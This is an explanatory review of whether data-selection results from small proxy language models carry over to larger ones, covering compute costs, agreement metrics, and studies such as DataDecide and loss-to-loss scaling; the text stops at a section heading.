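# Do data-selection effects measured on small proxy models carry over to larger language models?

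## What a proxy experiment measures and what it means for a result to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Before training one, developers decide which sources to include (web pages, books, code, scientific papers), how strictly to filter out bad pages, how many near-duplicates to delete, and in what proportions to mix what is left. One complete set of these decisions is called a data recipe. The recipe strongly affects the finished model, and there is little theory to predict which recipe is best, so developers compare them by experiment.

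Training a large model on every candidate recipe to find the best one would cost far too much. Developers instead train a small model, called the proxy model, on each candidate. They assume that the recipe that produces the best proxy model will also produce the best large model, called the target model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) calls this the standard approach, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that data teams at the leading AI companies use it routinely.

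The assumption isn't obviously true. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) points out that models change their behaviour as they grow. A change in the data could therefore help a small model and do nothing for a large one, or hurt it. People also mean different things when they say that a result from a small model "carries over", and some are much easier to achieve than others.

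### One test from start to finish

Suppose a team plans to train a model with 760 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This model is tiny by commercial standards, but it is the largest that Khaddaj and colleagues could afford to train repeatedly on an academic budget. The team has five candidate recipes for the training data. It draws a sample of about 1.1 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from each recipe and trains a proxy model with 57 million parameters on each sample.

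Everything except the data stays fixed across the five runs, including the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Two runs on the same recipe still produce slightly different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. A careful team therefore repeats each run, changing only the seed, and averages the results.

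Next the team scores the proxies, usually by their loss on text they have not seen. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.50 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 3%, and a loss of 2.70 means about 7%. The team can instead use a downstream benchmark, a set of test questions such as MMLU (school and professional exam subjects), with the percentage of correct answers as the score. Developers tend to care about benchmark accuracy, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes it as noisy or no better than guessing in small models. The paper also describes loss on generic text as a poor guide to benchmark results.

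The team then ranks the recipes and uses the top-ranked one for the single large run. In the companies that Wang and colleagues describe, a separate group trains the large model and tunes the learning rate and other settings to suit the chosen data. The data team therefore measures the loss of a proxy trained on recipe *i* under one fixed group of settings, but it wants to find the recipe that gives the lowest target loss with the best settings for that recipe. For a result to carry over, it has to hold when both the model size and the settings change.

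The large run happens once, on one recipe, so the team never finds out what the other four would have produced. If the large model turns out well, that is weak evidence that the proxies chose correctly, because a rejected recipe might have done better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) object that earlier developers judged their methods by one impressive model, or by how closely those methods predicted the scores of a few models, without seeing what the alternatives would have done. Testing the assumption properly requires training the target model on the rejected recipes too.

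### What the small runs cost

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual way to count the arithmetic. To process one token, a model uses each of its N parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training must then work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much, 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, so for D tokens

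C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, including part of the work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Researchers still use it because they mostly need ratios.

How fast training compute rises with model size depends on how many tokens the larger model gets. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that developers get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute by scaling parameters and tokens equally, so a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the tokens. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. That ratio has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla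 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the results under three ways of counting parameters and got a ratio of around 20 each time.

With D = 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², so training compute grows with the square of model size. A proxy with 57 million parameters needs about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a target with 760 million needs about 6.9 × 10¹⁹. The target is 13 times larger and needs about 178 times as much compute (Khaddaj and colleagues, who used these two sizes, give the figure as 175). If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the target would need only 13 times as much. The smallest proxy in the same work had 37 million parameters and trained on 840 million tokens, against 15.3 billion tokens for the target, so the target needed roughly 370 times as much compute.

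For the team with five recipes, all five proxy runs together therefore use less than 3% of the compute of one target run. The team could run three more seeds for every recipe and still use less than 12%.

Many developers no longer train at 20 tokens per parameter. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers can save money overall by training a small model long past the point where a larger one would have made better use of the training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A proxy trained at 20 would differ from that target in both size and tokens per parameter, and evidence that a result carries over across sizes doesn't necessarily show that it carries over across token ratios.

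### Four things "carries over" can mean

The target model will not reach the same loss as the proxy, so a result cannot carry over in the most literal sense. Kaplan and colleagues found that where data is plentiful, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so a thirteenfold increase in parameters alone should reduce the loss by about 18%. To predict the target's loss, a developer has to fit a curve to the losses of several model sizes and extend it.

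A weaker claim is that the *effect* stays the same size. If switching recipes lowers the proxy's loss by 0.10, it also lowers the target's loss by 0.10. Developers need something like this when the better recipe has a drawback. For example, a filter that discards most of the available text may be worth using only if the gain is large.

A still weaker claim is that the recipes keep the same ranking, even if the gaps between them change. The weakest claim is that the best recipe for the proxy is also the best for the target, regardless of how the others rank.

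Each claim implies the ones after it but none of the ones before it. A team that will train only one large model needs only the last claim, that the best choice stays the same. But most statistics researchers report concern the middle two claims, and readers can easily mistake good values for confirmation of the last.

### Measuring agreement

Four measures come up again and again in this literature.

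- **Pearson correlation** describes how closely the pairs of proxy and target scores lie along a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1.
- **Spearman correlation** is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. For n recipes without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a recipe's two ranks.
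- **Decision accuracy**, which Magnusson and colleagues use, is the share of all recipe pairs for which the proxy and the target agree on the winner. Guessing gives 50%. It is almost the same thing as an older statistic, Kendall's tau, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Top-k regret**, which Wang and colleagues use, supposes that the team trains the target on the proxy's k best recipes and keeps the best result. The regret is how much worse that result is than the best possible one.

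Here are invented losses for the five recipes.

| Recipe | Proxy loss | Target loss | Proxy rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 2.72 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3.52 | 2.70 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3.60 | 2.80 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3.80 | 2.95 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4.20 | 3.30 | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation is about 0.998. Only A and B swap places, each moving by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The proxy orders nine of the ten pairs correctly. It looks excellent on all three measures, but a team that trusts it will train on A when B is better. Its top-1 regret is 2.72 − 2.70 = 0.02. If the team can do two large runs and tries both A and B, the top-2 regret is zero.

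The correlation is 0.998 despite the wrong choice mostly because recipe E is so bad that it alone supplies about two thirds of the covariance. Without E, the correlation is 0.989. Without D as well, it is 0.93, and with only A and B, the two recipes that anyone would seriously consider, it is −1. A researcher can raise a correlation just by adding terrible recipes, so a reported value means little unless readers know how different the candidates were.

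Pearson correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects. The best and worst recipes differ by 0.70 in proxy loss and 0.60 in target loss. If all the target gaps were a tenth as large, the correlation would still be 0.998, but the choice of recipe would hardly matter.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss compatible with a given correlation r when someone picks the best of K candidates separately on each of several tasks. Correlation depends on squared errors, so mixing up two candidates separated by a small gap g adds error proportional to g², while the person who picks the wrong one loses g. Many small mistakes can therefore occur even when the correlation is high. Unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K, the correlation does not rule out any loss. With five candidates, any correlation up to about 0.707 is uninformative in this sense, and with 25 candidates,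 any up to about 0.941. These are worst cases, and real proxies usually do far better. Still, the correlation needed rises with the number of recipes, and teams are tempted to compare many recipes because proxies take little compute.

Decision accuracy has the same weakness. Viola takes the 25 datasets in DataDecide, a public collection of models trained for this kind of test, and imagines a proxy that puts the worst dataset first and the other 24 in perfect order. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 92%. A team that followed this ranking would train on the worst dataset of all and lose 7.6 percentage points of average benchmark accuracy. (With five recipes the same blunder would pull decision accuracy down to 60%, and someone would probably notice.)

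A proxy can also rank recipes poorly overall and still pick the best one. Suppose it identifies the true winner but puts the other four recipes in reverse order. Its Spearman correlation is 0 and its decision accuracy is 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but its regret is zero because it chose the best recipe. For a team that wants one recipe for one model, this proxy is more useful than the one in the table.

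Regret is the measure closest to the decision, so it deserves the most weight where a study reports it. But it depends on a few recipes at the top of the list, so one lucky run can change it a lot, and every increase in k requires another large training run. It also depends on knowing which recipe is really best for the target, which is hard. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, the benchmark accuracy of models with a billion parameters varied across seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If A and B differ by less than the variation between seeds, it may not mean anything to say that the proxy chose wrongly. Regret at least treats such a case as a small loss, whereas decision accuracy counts it as heavily as choosing a much worse recipe.

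### Where the practice came from

The idea dates back to at least 1994, when David Lewis and Jason Catlett showed that a classifier needing little computation could pick out the examples worth labelling for one that needed more. In *Selection via Proxy* (2019), Coleman, Yeh and colleagues applied it to deep learning, using image and text classifiers. Their proxies chose individual training examples, whereas today's mostly compare whole data recipes. On CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, they trained a 20-layer network, counted how often it got each image right and later got it wrong, and kept the half of the images with the highest counts. A 164-layer network trained on that half made about as many errors as one trained on all the images, and the whole process, including training the proxy, was 1.6 times faster.

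When Coleman and colleagues used a small model to select data from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, they could not remove much without raising the error. On one set of Amazon reviews, their selection did no better than picking at random. But selection by the large model failed in both cases too, so the failures came from the selection method rather than from the use of a small model. They could separate these two causes because their large image network took only about four hours to train on CIFAR10. They could also compare separate runs of that network. Small and large networks ranked the CIFAR10 images about as similarly as two runs of the same network did, so one could not reasonably expect closer agreement.

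Developers of language models began applying the approach to whole datasets. Wang and colleagues list DataComp-LM and Meta's Llama 3 among its users. DataComp-LM, an open dataset project, compared recipes at a single small size, while Llama 3's developers fitted curves through several sizes. By then the proxies often used hundreds of times less compute than their targets, instead of about ten times less, and checking them against the large model took most of the compute.

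## Training small and large models on the same datasets and comparing their losses

Khaddaj and colleagues trained a small and a large model on each of ten datasets. They then checked whether the datasets that gave the small models low loss also gave the large models low loss.

### The ten datasets and the six tests

Six of the datasets are ordinary sources of text. Five each contain one kind: arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia articles, academic papers from the Semantic Scholar database, and Markdown files from a collection of code. The sixth is a random sample of a mixture of web pages and other text that the company MosaicML assembled for its own models.

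The other four datasets came from algorithms that select training examples to suit a chosen task. They selected from C4, a large collection of web pages, to suit SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. One method, DsDm, estimates how much each example would help and keeps the most helpful. DSIR resamples C4 to resemble SQuAD, and a third method uses a classifier to recognise similar text. The last dataset reverses DsDm by keeping the examples that should hurt most, which shows how models behave on especially unsuitable data.

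The target model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies had 37, 57, 125, 220 and 350 million (the main text rounds the smallest to 40 million). Every model was trained at roughly the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

Khaddaj and colleagues then measured losses on six test sets. C4 and the Pile are collections of general text, so the loss covers every token. The other four are tasks: SQuAD, TriviaQA (trivia questions), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a short description). For SQuAD, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, they counted only the loss on the answer.

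### How well the losses agreed

Each test set gives ten pairs of losses, one pair per training dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the target's losses explained by a linear fit on the proxy's losses. This R² is the square of the Pearson correlation, so an R² of 0.65 means a correlation of about 0.81.

| Test set | R² for the 57M proxy (175 times less compute) | R² for the 37M proxy (370 times less compute) |
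|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 0.97 | – |
| The Pile | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 | 0.46 |

They give no exact value for TriviaQA with the 37M proxy, but they name it along with SQuAD as a test on which that proxy did poorly. (An appendix describes the 57M proxy as having 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute than the target. The caption and axis label of the graph with these results both give 175.)

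These numbers are high for such a large gap in compute, and agreement generally improved as the proxies grew. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that only very small proxies tend to predict the target badly. That seems a little generous, because agreement on SQuAD was already down to 0.65 with the 57M proxy. SQuAD also deserves more weight than the other five tests, since it is the task for which the three methods selected data. The proxies agreed least with the target on this task, where the setup is much like that of a developer comparing selection methods for a particular task.

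Poor tuning may be part of the problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of several sizes with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, so small models are easier to tune badly. If poor tuning raises the loss more on some datasets than on others, it will distort the ranking of the datasets.

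Chance may also be part of the explanation. With only ten datasets, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.36 to 0.95. For the 37M proxy, whose correlation on SQuAD was about 0.68, it runs from 0.08 to 0.92. These intervals are rough because they assume the datasets are a random sample, but they are wide enough that the drop from 0.65 to 0.46 could be due to chance.

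### Small models that fail the task can still predict the large model's loss

On HellaSwag and COPA (a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event), some of the proxies did no better than random guessing, while the target did much better. The proxies' losses still correlated highly with the target's, which is possible because of how accuracy works.

A proxy's loss can show which data recipe is better even when its accuracy is zero with both. Suppose a question has several possible one-word endings. A proxy trained on recipe A gives the correct ending a probability of 2%, and one trained on recipe B gives it 4%. Both give the most likely wrong ending 6%, so both get the question wrong. But the loss on the correct ending is 3.91 with A and 3.22 with B, which shows that B helps. Now suppose the target model gives the correct ending 10% with A and 20% with B, and the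 wrong one 12% both times. The target then gets the question right only with B.

Loss on the correct answer can also mislead, because it ignores the wrong answers. If recipe B had raised the probability of the tempting wrong ending just as much, the loss would have improved without any gain in accuracy. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) checked how much this matters across six training datasets. For a given task, models from all six fell on roughly the same curve relating the loss on correct answers to the error rate, although the pattern was less clean at high losses. When the loss was measured on the training text instead, each dataset had its own curve. So a team comparing datasets should measure the proxy's loss on the task it cares about, as Khaddaj and colleagues did.

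### Agreement on single questions

The results so far are averages over whole test sets. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the 57M proxy with the target on individual test examples, again across the ten training datasets. They show one example from each of three tasks, with an R² of 0.97 for the HellaSwag example, 0.91 for the LAMBADA example and 0.65 for the SQuAD example.

The spread over all the questions is more informative than single examples, which might not be typical. Agreement was high on the great majority of HellaSwag questions. It varied much more on SQuAD questions, and the 37M proxy did somewhat worse than the 57M one. Some questions have a negative R², which is impossible for a squared correlation, so these values may not be comparable with those in the table.

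Small and large models can have similar average losses even when their losses on individual questions differ, because those differences tend to cancel out. The average is usually enough for choosing a dataset. But finding which training examples led to a particular answer, another use of proxies that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, requires the models to agree on that answer.

### A possible reason for the regularity

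Loss-to-loss scaling may be one reason a model with 57 million parameters responds to data so much like one with 760 million. As models trained on the same dataset improve, their losses on two different texts tend to fall together along a smooth curve.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on general text with loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Checkpoints trained on the same dataset fell on nearly the same curve, whatever the model's size. Replacing the transformer, the standard design for language models, with a very different design called Mamba also made little difference. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. The area between the fitted curves was about 0.22 for a change of data and 0.02 for a change of size.

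If this holds generally, a proxy and a target trained on the same recipe lie on the same curve, with the target further along it. A recipe that makes a small model better at a task than expected from its general ability would then do the same for a large one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found an equally smooth curve for Mamba on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

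But each of these curves describes one dataset, and a developer has to compare several. In the same work, two models with 417 million parameters had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. On the test questions, the model trained on C4 had an average loss of 4.78, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational content, had an average loss of 4.04. Lourie and colleagues, whose method relies on the link between general loss and ability, warn that this link does not hold when the training data changes. They recommend the method for comparing model designs, not datasets.

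Brandfonbrener and colleagues get closer to the developer's problem because they compare models trained on different datasets. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and paired up models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens. If L₀ is the loss on some test after training on one dataset, and L₁ is the loss on the same test after training on another, then

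L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses on that test that a model of unlimited size could reach with unlimited data from each dataset. K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of datasets. The fits also usually predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times more compute than any model used in the fitting, although the fits were noisier on some tasks than on HellaSwag.

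When K and κ are both 1, the formula reduces to L₁ = L₀ + (E₁ − E₀). The gap between the two datasets is then the same at every scale, so the dataset that gives a small model the lower loss also gives a large model the lower loss. With other values, the gap changes as models improve. The table below lists the fitted constants for HellaSwag, with FineWeb-Edu as the comparison dataset (E₀ = 2.12). The last two columns apply the formula to a weaker and a stronger model.

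| Training data | K | κ | E₁ | Loss when FineWeb-Edu gives 3.62 | Loss when FineWeb-Edu gives 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.98 | 1.05 | 2.08 | 3.58 | 2.55 |
| SmolLM Corpus (mixed) | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2.10 | 3.61 | 2.61 |
| SlimPajama (mixed) | 1.11 | 0.95 | 2.08 | 3.71 | 2.65 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.60 | 0.74 | 2.39 | 4.55 | 3.35 |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.64 | 0.74 | 2.48 | 4.69 | 3.46 |

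Code is much worse than web text for HellaSwag at both levels. The gap between StarCoder and FineWeb-Edu shrinks from 1.07 to 0.84, but a proxy of any size would rank them correctly. SlimPajama starts 0.09 behind FineWeb-Edu and ends 0.03 behind, and if the formula keeps holding, it moves ahead once the loss falls to about 2.3. This crossover may not be real, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that E₀ and E₁ are hard to estimate. Even so, loss-to-loss scaling can produce a very high correlation across varied datasets and leave the order of similar ones uncertain.

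### Very different datasets make prediction look easier

Most of the ten datasets that Khaddaj and colleagues compared differ from each other about as much as code differs from web text. A model trained only on Markdown files will predict web pages badly at any size, and a model trained on text from C4 should do well on C4. In practice, teams are more likely to choose between two filters for the same web pages.

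This matters because a correlation falls when the candidates become more alike, even if each prediction is as accurate as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. With the five invented recipes from the previous section, removing D and E lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.998 to about 0.93. The Spearman correlation fell much further, from 0.9 to 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5, because the proxy ranks the remaining three A, B, C and the target ranks them B, A, C.

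A simple formula gives a sense of how strong the effect can be. Let s be the standard deviation of the target losses that the straight line predicts, and σ the standard deviation of the errors around it. Then

R² = s² / (s² + σ²).

An R² of 0.99 means that the errors are about a tenth as large as the spread between candidates. If a team chooses among candidates a tenth as spread out, and the errors stay the same size, R² falls to about 0.5. For SQuAD, where R² starts at 0.65, halving the spread lowers it to 0.32.

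If the target's losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, an R² of 0.99 leaves typical errors of 0.04 in loss, twice the gap between recipes A and B. Range may also partly explain the lower R² on the Pile. Judging by the graphs' axes, the proxies' losses covered only about half as wide a range there as on C4.

The formula might be too pessimistic, though. Two versions of the same web text probably fall on the same side of the line, so much of the error would cancel when a team compares them. Ten datasets, only a few of them closely related, aren't enough to test this. Khaddaj and colleagues also seem to have trained only one language model of each size on each dataset, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error is noise between seeds.

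They also tested some subtler changes on image classifiers. They removed up to 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10, either at random or by how similar or influential the images were for a particular test image. They then compared small networks with ones eight times as wide, averaging eight networks for each version of the data. For four randomly chosen test images, the R² between the small and wide networks' results was between 0.97 and 0.99. This is encouraging, but some versions lacked as much as 75% of the images in the test image's own class. Removing that many would again widen the range of results, which tends to raise R².

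### The target was small too

A target with 760 million parameters is large enough to test a 57M proxy meaningfully, but it is much smaller than the models developers care about. Even Chinchilla, from 2022, used roughly 8,400 times as much training compute as this target, a far bigger step than the 175-fold one from proxy to target that Khaddaj and colleagues tested.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat whether proxy results carry over to larger models as a question of external validity, meaning whether an effect measured in one setting also holds in another. They argue that proxy experiments alone can't answer it and that researchers must also train larger models to check. Long extrapolations sometimes work, and they cite DeepSeek's developers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models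 that used 1,000 times less compute. But they find many more failures when researchers predict across different training recipes, which choosing data requires.

The target was also trained differently from real ones. Wang and colleagues found that proxies with ordinary fixed settings can rank recipes badly when developers tune the target separately for each recipe. Every language model Khaddaj and colleagues compared was trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, so their results don't cover targets trained at far higher ratios, such as Llama 3 8B.

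## Predicting which of two datasets wins: the DataDecide experiments

Ten mostly dissimilar datasets are too few to show whether a small model can tell which of two similar data recipes is better. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built DataDecide to test this more thoroughly. They trained models of 14 sizes, including the target size, on each of 25 recipes, so they could also check how the recipes rejected by small models performed at the target size. The training took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. They released the models, data and test results, which other researchers have since used to look for better prediction methods.

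### The recipes, the models and the rule for picking a winner

A few of the recipes are well-known web datasets, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Most are variations on a dataset and reflect choices that developers face in practice. For example, the suite has five versions of Dolma 1.7, a mixture of web pages, code, Reddit posts and other sources: complete, without code, without code or mathematics, without Reddit, and without Flan (a collection of tasks written as instructions). Three recipes blend Dolma 1.7 with DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web data from the DataComp-LM project, in different proportions. Others keep only the pages that a quality classifier scores highest, from the top 3% to the top 20%.

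The models range from about 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio, because developers often train past that ratio. The smallest models trained on 0.4 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion. With 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds, the suite has 25 × 14 × 3 = 1,050 models. Magnusson and colleagues ran all the 1B models to the end but, to save compute, capped the second and third runs of the smaller models at 25% of the compute of a 1B run.

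DataDecide tested every model on OLMES, a set of ten multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU, HellaSwag, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge) and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Small models are bad at answering with a letter, so the test computes the probability that the model would continue the question with each option's text and adjusts it for length. The option with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's answer.

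A recipe's final score is the accuracy of its 1B models, averaged over the ten benchmarks and the three seeds. In each pair, the recipe with the higher score wins. Decision accuracy is calculated over all 300 pairs.

### About four pairs in five

Ranking the recipes by the accuracy of 150M-parameter models gives the right winner in about 80% of pairs. This figure applies to training one proxy model per recipe, because Magnusson and colleagues scored each seed's ranking separately and then averaged the results.

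Training a 150M model on 15 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training a 1B model on 100 billion tokens takes about 7.1 × 10²⁰, or 52 times as many. All 25 proxy runs together therefore use about half the compute of one target run.

Decision accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of percentage points. A larger model stopped partway through training predicts the better dataset about as well as a smaller model trained to the end with the same compute.

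Whether 80% is good enough depends on which pairs the proxy gets wrong. Viola looked at the recipe that ranked first at each of the 13 smaller sizes. That recipe came within one percentage point of the best 1B result for only four sizes. The best and worst recipes are only 7.6 points apart, so losing more than a point is a fairly large mistake. Viola also found that no size gets more than 89% of the pairs right.

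The released test results probably make the largest proxies look slightly worse than they are. According to *Meta Models* (2026), those results stop 89% of the way through training for the 530M models and 41% for the 750M models. Viola also treats the 1B averages as exact, although they too contain some seed noise.

### Some benchmarks are much easier to predict than others

The 80% refers to the average over ten benchmarks. On single benchmarks, the compute needed varies enormously. ARC Easy is predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target used, which is about the size of the smallest models in the suite. (In their summary for Ai2's website, Magnusson and colleagues give a more cautious factor of 10,000, for both ARC Easy and MMLU.)

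HellaSwag needs much more compute. Across the smallest models, extra compute hardly improves the predictions, but past a certain point they improve steadily. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, follow the same pattern. A team that tested only very small proxies on these benchmarks might conclude that its recipes were equally good, when its models were too small to show the difference.

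On BoolQ, no model smaller than 1B predicts the winner much better than guessing, though partly trained 1B models do. But BoolQ is also the only benchmark on which the 1B models do not score meaningfully better than a trivial strategy. If their final scores are mostly noise, there is no real ranking for a proxy to predict, and we can learn little from the smaller models' failure about whether data effects carry over.

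### Why answer likelihood works better than accuracy in small models

Since answer probabilities can reveal the better recipe even when a proxy gets every question wrong, Magnusson and colleagues tested several ways of using them. For N questions, the two simplest are

correct probability = (1/N) Σ P(correct answer | question)

margin = (1/N) Σ [P(correct answer | question) − P(likeliest wrong answer | question)].

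DataDecide also tried total probability, which adds up the probabilities of all the answer options, and a normalised version, which divides the correct option's probability by that total. It used these measures only to score the proxies, and still ranked the 1B models by accuracy.

In small models, correct probability and total probability predicted the winner better than accuracy did on five of the ten benchmarks. On the other five, all the measures did about equally well. Margin and normalised probability behaved much like accuracy. The result for margin is surprising because a model gets a question right exactly when its margin on that question is positive, so one might expect margin to predict future accuracy best.

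An invented example shows how the margin between the probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong one can fail to identify the better dataset. Suppose a small proxy trained on recipe A gives the correct answer a probability of 2.0% and the most likely wrong answer 2.1%, while a proxy trained on recipe B gives them 3.0% and 3.2%. Both proxies get the question wrong. The margin is −0.1 percentage points for A and −0.2 for B, which slightly favours A, but a difference that small could easily be noise. The correct answer's probability is 50% higher with B. Recipe B probably contains more text on the subject, which raises the probability of every plausible answer, and a larger model can learn from the same text which answer is right.

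Total probability fits this explanation, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones yet works about as well as correct probability. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that total probability may indicate how much relevant text a model was trained on.

Correct probability and total probability lose their advantage in larger proxies. As compute grows, their predictions stay about equally good or, on some benchmarks, get worse. Accuracy and margin usually overtake them once the proxy's compute is within a factor of ten of the target's. This makes sense if the larger models have begun to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because relevant text alone is then no longer the main difference between recipes.

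Ranking recipes by correct probability instead of accuracy helped most on programming. HumanEval and MBPP ask a model to write short programs, which the small models can hardly ever do, so ranking by accuracy was little better than guessing. Correct probability raised decision accuracy to about 80%. Magnusson and colleagues report decision accuracy of more than 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, HumanEval and MBPP using only 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount used for a 10M-parameter model.

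The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH. Decision accuracy stayed near chance until Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the 1B models by correct probability, which raised it above 80%. Accuracy probably failed as a target because 1B models solve very few of these problems, so their scores barely separate the recipes. But with the new ranking, the proxy predicts which 1B model will assign the reference solution a higher probability, whereas a developer wants to know which model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether replacing accuracy with correct probability in the target ranking is justified.

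*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) made this substitution on a larger set of benchmarks. It used bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table gives the share of dataset pairs for which 150M models correctly predicted the better dataset at 1B, with the same measure used at both sizes.

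| Benchmark | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Bits per byte gave better predictions on 90% of the benchmarks tested. These results show that the effect of data on likelihood carries over very well from 150M to 1B parameters. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the two columns predict different rankings.

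### Noise and spread

Magnusson and colleagues explain most of the differences in predictability between benchmarks with two quantities. The *noise* is how much a recipe's score varies from one seed to another, and the *spread* is how much the average scores of different recipes vary. A benchmark is predictable when the spread is large compared with the noise. MMLU is predictable because its noise is low, and ARC Easy because its spread is wide.

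Suppose recipe B is truly one point better than recipe A at the proxy's size, and each run's score has a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (√2), and B scores higher 76% of the time. Halving the standard deviation of each run's score, or doubling the true gap, raises this to 92%. Averaging three seeds per recipe instead raises it to 89% but triples the compute.

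The same reasoning works for a whole set of recipes. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and σ, and the target ranking is exact and has the same true order, then

decision accuracy = ½ + arctan(s/σ)/π.

When the spread equals the noise, this gives 75%. A spread-to-noise ratio of 2 gives 85%, and a ratio of 4 gives 92%. A proxy needs a ratio of only about 1.4 to rank 80% of pairs correctly, but each further percentage point requires a larger increase in the ratio.

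Heineman and colleagues tested this account on the DataDecide models. They measured signal as the largest score gap between any two recipes and noise as the variation in score between the last few checkpoints of a single run, dividing both by the average score. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training and seems to be a good substitute for retraining with new seeds. In 20 extra 1B runs, the checkpoint variation closely tracked the noise from different starting parameters (R² of 0.82) and from different orders of the training data (R² of 0.86).

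Across the OLMES benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise predicted it alone. The remaining variation could come from data recipes whose ranking truly changes as models grow, which this ratio can't detect.

Their results also suggest some improvements that take little extra compute. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both the proxies and the targets, raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, so more test questions are not always better if the extra ones mostly add noise.

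### Fitted curves did no better than ranking at one size

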